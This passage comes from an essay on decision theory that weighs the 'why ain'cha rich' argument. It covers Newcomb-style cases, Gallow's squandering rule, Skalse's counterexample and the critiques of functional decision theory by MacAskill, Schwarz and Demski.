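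Chappell's distinction easily handles the demon case, since being a bad reasoner is worth $1 million there, but taking $20 is still better than taking $10. The distinction is less decisive against the view of the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that it is rational to act on whatever disposition is best to have. Joe's death seems to count against this view, but Gauthier's followers can reply that it was a rare accident and that the same disposition had protected Joe until then.

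### Money earned and money inherited

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the debate as a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier game with transparent boxes. Fred saw $1 million in one box and left the $1,000 in the other. Erica, who saw an empty box, took the $1,000. Fred ended up much richer, but Erica still thinks he chose badly. She says she and Fred faced different choices because they had different evidence. So Erica already accepts that riches show rationality only when the comparison is fair.

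Chloe looks for a fair comparison throughout the conversation. She first suggests that your choice is irrational if the other option would have paid more, on average, in the circumstances you can expect given your choice. But suppose you must choose between two doors, and a predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time has put $100 behind the door he expected you not to choose. Whichever door you choose pays $20 on average, while the other would have paid $80. Chloe's test therefore fails, because it makes both choices irrational.

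After two more attempts, she settles on comparing how much each option squanders. An option squanders the average amount the other option would have paid in the same circumstances, minus what you actually get. The rational choice is the one that squanders less.

Erica tests this on a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time expected you to take Y. Otherwise, X is empty.

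| Your choice | You get, on average | The other option would have paid | Squandered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 |
| Either door | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

Chloe's rule recommends two-boxing, permits either door and requires her to take envelope X. Erica takes envelope Y and averages twice as much money. Chloe replies that we should judge people by the wealth they create, not the wealth they end up with, just as we wouldn't call someone a wise investor for inheriting a fortune.

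The comparison with an heir suits Newcomb's problem, where the million is in the box before anyone chooses. It is less convincing for the envelopes. The $20 in envelope Y was there whatever the predictor expected, so Chloe, who left it behind, can't say she never had the opportunity to take it. Her best answer is that Erica left more behind, but this will persuade only people who already think that money you could have had matters more than money you can expect to get.

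Erica isn't persuaded. She thinks she deserves credit for the millions because leaving the $1,000 is evidence that they are there. Chloe finds this hard to understand, since they both agree that leaving the $1,000 didn't cause anyone to put the millions there.

### A payoff that shouldn't matter

Weatherson thinks that evidential decision theorists can't consistently use the argument from riches, because there are cases where it counts against them. In his example, you see how a fair coin lands and then say "Up" or "Down". A demon hears you but can't see the coin, and tries to guess how it landed. The demon is extremely good at predicting your strategy, meaning what you would say after each result. You receive:

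| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, you say "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, you say "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, you say "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, you say "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, you should obviously say "Up", and the demon knows that you will. What you should say after tails depends on the demon's prediction. If the demon expects "Up" after tails too, hearing "Up" tells it nothing, so it guesses at random. It also guesses at random if you surprise it by saying "Down". But if it expects "Down" after tails, it will take "Up" to mean heads and "Down" to mean tails. Once the coin has landed tails, your average payoffs are therefore:

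| | Demon expects "Up" after tails | Demon expects "Down" after tails |
|---|---|---|
| You say "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| You say "Down" | 22 | 44 |

Under EDT, you assume that the demon has predicted you correctly, so you compare 34 with 44 and say "Down". Versions of CDT differ on cases like this. Some recommend "Down", as EDT does, some permit either answer, and Joyce's makes the answer depend on how likely you thought each choice was when you started deliberating. Gallow's theory, Weatherson's main example, compares the total of each row. Since 34 + 40 is more than 22 + 44, it recommends "Up".

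| | Average after heads | Average after tails | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| You follow EDT | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| You follow Gallow's theory | 220 | 34 | 127 |

Followers of Gallow's theory average 127, about three times the 42 that followers of the other theory average, but Weatherson doesn't think this makes Gallow's theory better. If we replace the payoff of 400 with x, Gallow's followers average (108 + x) / 4, which is more than 42 only if x is above 60. Lowering x from 70 to 50 would therefore change which theory the argument from riches favors. But the theories differ only on what to do after tails, and you can receive x only after heads, so neither theory's advice after tails depends on x.

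Weatherson concludes that the argument shows which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start, which isn't the right standard for a theory that judges acts by what can still happen. He leaves open whether it suits theories that reject this way of judging acts, such as UDT. UDT recommends saying "Up" after tails if x is above 60 and "Down" if x is below 60, so its advice switches at the same value of x as the ranking of the overall averages.

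An evidential decision theorist could answer that we should compare only people with the same information. Among people who see tails, those who follow EDT get 44 and the others get 34. Among people who see heads, everyone says "Up", so their different winnings can't show that anyone chose badly. Ahmed defends EDT in the same way in the baseball case. Schwarz replies that this defense judges EDT by its own standard, and that reply applies here too.

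### A problem for any theory

Weatherson suspects that the argument from riches can be used against other theories too. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a method for using it against any decision theory.

Let X be any decision theory. You may take only one of two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box is empty if X permits taking it, and contains $2,000 if X forbids taking it. You know all this.

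| What theory X permits | Opaque box | A follower of X gets | Someone else could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In the first two rows, anyone who does the opposite of what X recommends ends up $1,000 richer than X's followers. The result in the third row is weaker, because a follower of X who happens to take the transparent box does as well as anybody, though X also permits leaving with nothing. If X's advice depends on a person's prior credences, we can make the rule for filling the box depend on them too.

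Suppose we add a special instruction for this problem to theory X. The result is a new theory, and we can fill the box according to what the *new* theory permits. So no theory can guarantee its followers at least as much money as everyone else in every problem of this kind.

For an ordinary theory such as CDT, the recipe comes close to a paradox. If you could work out that CDT forbids taking the opaque box, you would know that it contained $2,000, and CDT would then require you to take it. If you could work out that CDT permits taking it, you would know that it was empty, and CDT would then forbid taking it. CDT can therefore give a definite answer only if you can't work out what it is. This makes the case stranger than Newcomb's problem, and a defender of CDT could reasonably deny that it counts against the theory.

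But the case is hard to dismiss as rigged. Skalse notes that whoever fills the box only needs to work out what theory X permits, without predicting your choice or even knowing which theory you follow. Everyone then faces the same two boxes with the same contents, so X's followers can't complain, as two-boxers do, that other people were given better options.

One could still say that theory X gives the right advice if it recommends the transparent box, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. Skalse finds this plausible but awkward, because someone who follows a different theory and takes the $2,000 surely isn't making a mistake. The rational choice would then have to depend on which theory you already follow.

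### When two people face the same choice

Another way to resist Skalse's conclusion is to deny that followers of different theories face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three ways two people's situations could be equivalent. The situations are physically equivalent if the same acts have the same consequences, experientially equivalent if both people observe the same things, and epistemically equivalent if both have the same credences. People who follow different theories, and know which one they follow, can have different credences about what they will do and what that would reveal, even when they see identical boxes.

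If a fair comparison requires people to have the same credences, neither Skalse's recipe nor the original argument from riches has any force. The argument from riches fails this requirement because a one-boxer who knows that she one-boxes expects the box to contain the million, while a two-boxer who knows that he two-boxes expects it to be empty. Weatherson uses this point to answer Ahmed's objection to Wells's case.

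In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz imagines hosting a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT can order from a five-star menu, while guests who have endorsed EDT must choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT group eats better, but this doesn't show that they are more rational, because the two groups had different options. Similarly, people who fly first class tend to be rich, but buying the ticket doesn't make them rich.

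Everyone agrees about the dinner. They disagree about which people in Newcomb's problem have the same choice:

| People face the same choice if they share | Who does better in the ordinary problem | Who does better with transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The information they have when choosing (Ahmed) | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
| Every relevant fact outside their control (Schwarz) | Two-boxers | Two-boxers |
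| The rules of the game (functional decision theory) | One-boxers | One-boxers |

Schwarz favours the middle row because he thinks practical rationality is about doing the best you can in the situation you are in. But he admits that he can't defend this without assuming something his opponents reject, and he thinks they can't defend their rows without doing the same. In his view, the argument from riches always begs the question.

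That seems right about Newcomb's problem, where each way of comparing people is natural if you accept the theory that goes with it. But we can still learn something from winnings in other cases. In Wells's example, a fair coin fills everyone's box, without any predictor, and paying $3,000 for a free box is foolish according to all three rows.

### Losing money when you could walk away

Oesterheld and Conitzer rely on a narrower complaint than the argument from riches. They object that causal decision theorists *voluntarily lose* money, not that they win less than other people. In the Adversarial Offer, buying a box loses the buyer 25 cents on average, while refusing costs nothing.

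A theory fails this test if it tells you to choose an option that loses money on average when another option would leave you exactly as rich as you were, whatever anyone has predicted. Two-boxers don't fail it in Newcomb's problem, because they leave at least $1,000 richer. The dinner guests with the rat meat don't fail it either, since their host gave them no better option. The test therefore avoids most of the dispute about who was offered what, because a buyer who loses money can't claim that only other people were given the chance to refuse.

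Skalse's recipe doesn't make every theory fail the test. In the original version, nobody risks their own money, and the worst result is to leave with nothing. Suppose instead that the $1,000 is already yours and you can spend it on the opaque box. A theory that permits the purchase fails, because the box is empty and a buyer loses $1,000. But a theory that forbids the purchase passes. Its followers miss a chance to make $1,000 but keep the money they started with.

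A rule for filling boxes can make any theory miss a gain, but it can't make a theory lose money if the theory recommends refusing the bet and refusing is free. So CDT's losses aren't just an example of every theory doing badly somewhere.

Gallow's rule about squandering fails the test as well. Suppose the seller offers a single box for $1, and she has put $3 in it only if she predicted that you would refuse. She is right 75 per cent of the time. If you buy the box, you lose 25 cents on average, which you would have saved by refusing. If you refuse, the box probably contains $3, and buying it would have gained you 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25 on average. Buying squanders less, so the rule tells you to buy. Chloe could say that she creates more wealth than someone who refuses, but she would lose money on average by buying.

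Passing the test shows little, since someone who refuses every bet always passes it but misses every good bet. The test also doesn't specify when to take the average. Paying Omega after tails fails the test if we average after the toss and passes if we average before it, so we can't use the test to settle whether UDT is right to recommend paying.

### Does functional decision theory get more utility?

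Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT, make the most ambitious claims about winning. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say you should treat your decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast depends on the same function, so you take one box.

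Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theory (FDT) gets more utility than causal decision theory (CDT) in Newcomb's problem, more than evidential decision theory (EDT) in the smoking lesion problem, and more than both in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, so critics of EDT say that its advice not to smoke is pointless. In the hitchhiker problem, a driver who can read your intentions will rescue you from the desert only if you will pay her later. Under both CDT and EDT, you should keep your money once you are safe, so she leaves behind anyone who follows either theory.

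William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that it isn't clear what Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they claim that functional decision theory (FDT) does better. Sometimes they seem to be talking about how well a person who follows FDT will do over a lifetime, and sometimes about average results when someone faces the same problem repeatedly. Causal and evidential decision theory are meant to say which acts are right, but a theory about which procedure is best to follow answers a different question. MacAskill compares mixing up the two to confusing the rules of chess, which determine who has won, with advice about how to play. The best procedure for a real person would probably be a set of rough rules that looks nothing like FDT.

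The best decision procedure also depends on how others treat the people who follow it. MacAskill says that if people burned followers of functional decision theory (FDT) at the stake, he would hope that his child followed any other theory. Schwarz makes the same point in *On Functional Decision Theory*, using an example in which someone gives followers of FDT only bad options. A commenter replies that this kind of persecution doesn't count against FDT, because no theory can protect its followers from it. That is fair, but two-boxers can give the same reply, since they say that Newcomb's predictor persecutes them.

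Yudkowsky and Soares try to exclude such cases by limiting their claim to "fair" problems, where your beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on your behaviour in the problem at hand. Schwarz asks what "depends" means. If it means that your behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means causal influence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. FDT may usually do better on some third meaning, but Schwarz thinks that meaning would be tailored to FDT.

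Abram Demski offers a clearer standard in reply to MacAskill. He says UDT gets the most utility in the sense that its policies have the highest expected value according to its own prior. MacAskill objects that this standard can give silly advice. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but after tasting both, you prefer hummus. Going by your prior, you would still choose avocado. Demski answers that this misunderstands how UDT works, because the best policy by your prior is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer.

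Demski is right about the sandwiches. But UDT is defined as the theory that maximises expected value according to its prior, so it is bound to meet this standard, just as CDT and EDT are bound to meet theirs. This will not persuade people who think you should use your present information, MacAskill among them. He holds that when you know exactly what each option will bring, you should choose the best one, and his case of the visible bomb shows that FDT violates this principle.

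Schwarz has a different case in which followers of FDT seem to do badly. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. You also think that your father faced the same decision and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might never have existed. Say that a miserable life is worth 1 to you, a happy one 10 and not existing 0, and that your father followed FDT with 95 per cent probability. Then FDT values the two options like this:

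Have children: 1

Don't have children: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

If you follow FDT, you therefore have children and are miserable. You already exist, so if you follow CDT, you don't have children and you enjoy a life worth 10. A commenter objects that the story is inconsistent if it is certain that every generation follows FDT and reasons the same way. Schwarz replies that he didn't mean this to be certain, and that he can't see any statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here.

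FDT may not recommend one-boxing as often as its defenders would like. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. This predictor isn't running anything like your decision procedure, so under FDT the forecast should count as merely correlated with your choice, and FDT should recommend taking both boxes. The same would apply to Neal's predictor, who sorts people by education or height. Predictors like these are the easiest to build, so FDT would have its largest advantage over CDT in cases that are very hard to arrange.

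It is also hard to say when a predictor is running your procedure. MacAskill describes two calculators whose displays match, except that the second shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. They are doing different calculations if the minus sign means "negative" on both, but the same calculation in different notation if it means "positive" on the second. MacAskill thinks that nothing about the machines themselves determines which description is right, and therefore that nothing determines what FDT recommends. Demski answers that other theories face similar difficulties when applied to computer programs, and that FDT at least tries to deal with them. This may be true, but it weakens the claim that FDT already does better.

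Schwarz accepts that selfish people who follow FDT often do better, on average, than selfish people who follow CDT. He doubts that this is the right test, and he thinks agents can get the same benefits another way. Someone with a strong sense of pride might prefer exposure to paying a blackmailer. CDT would then recommend refusing to pay, and blackmailers who knew this would leave that person alone. Two prisoners who cared about each other's sentences as much as their own would both stay silent. Schwarz thinks someone designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours could give it CDT and make it care about other people. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but it would rarely face problems of that kind.
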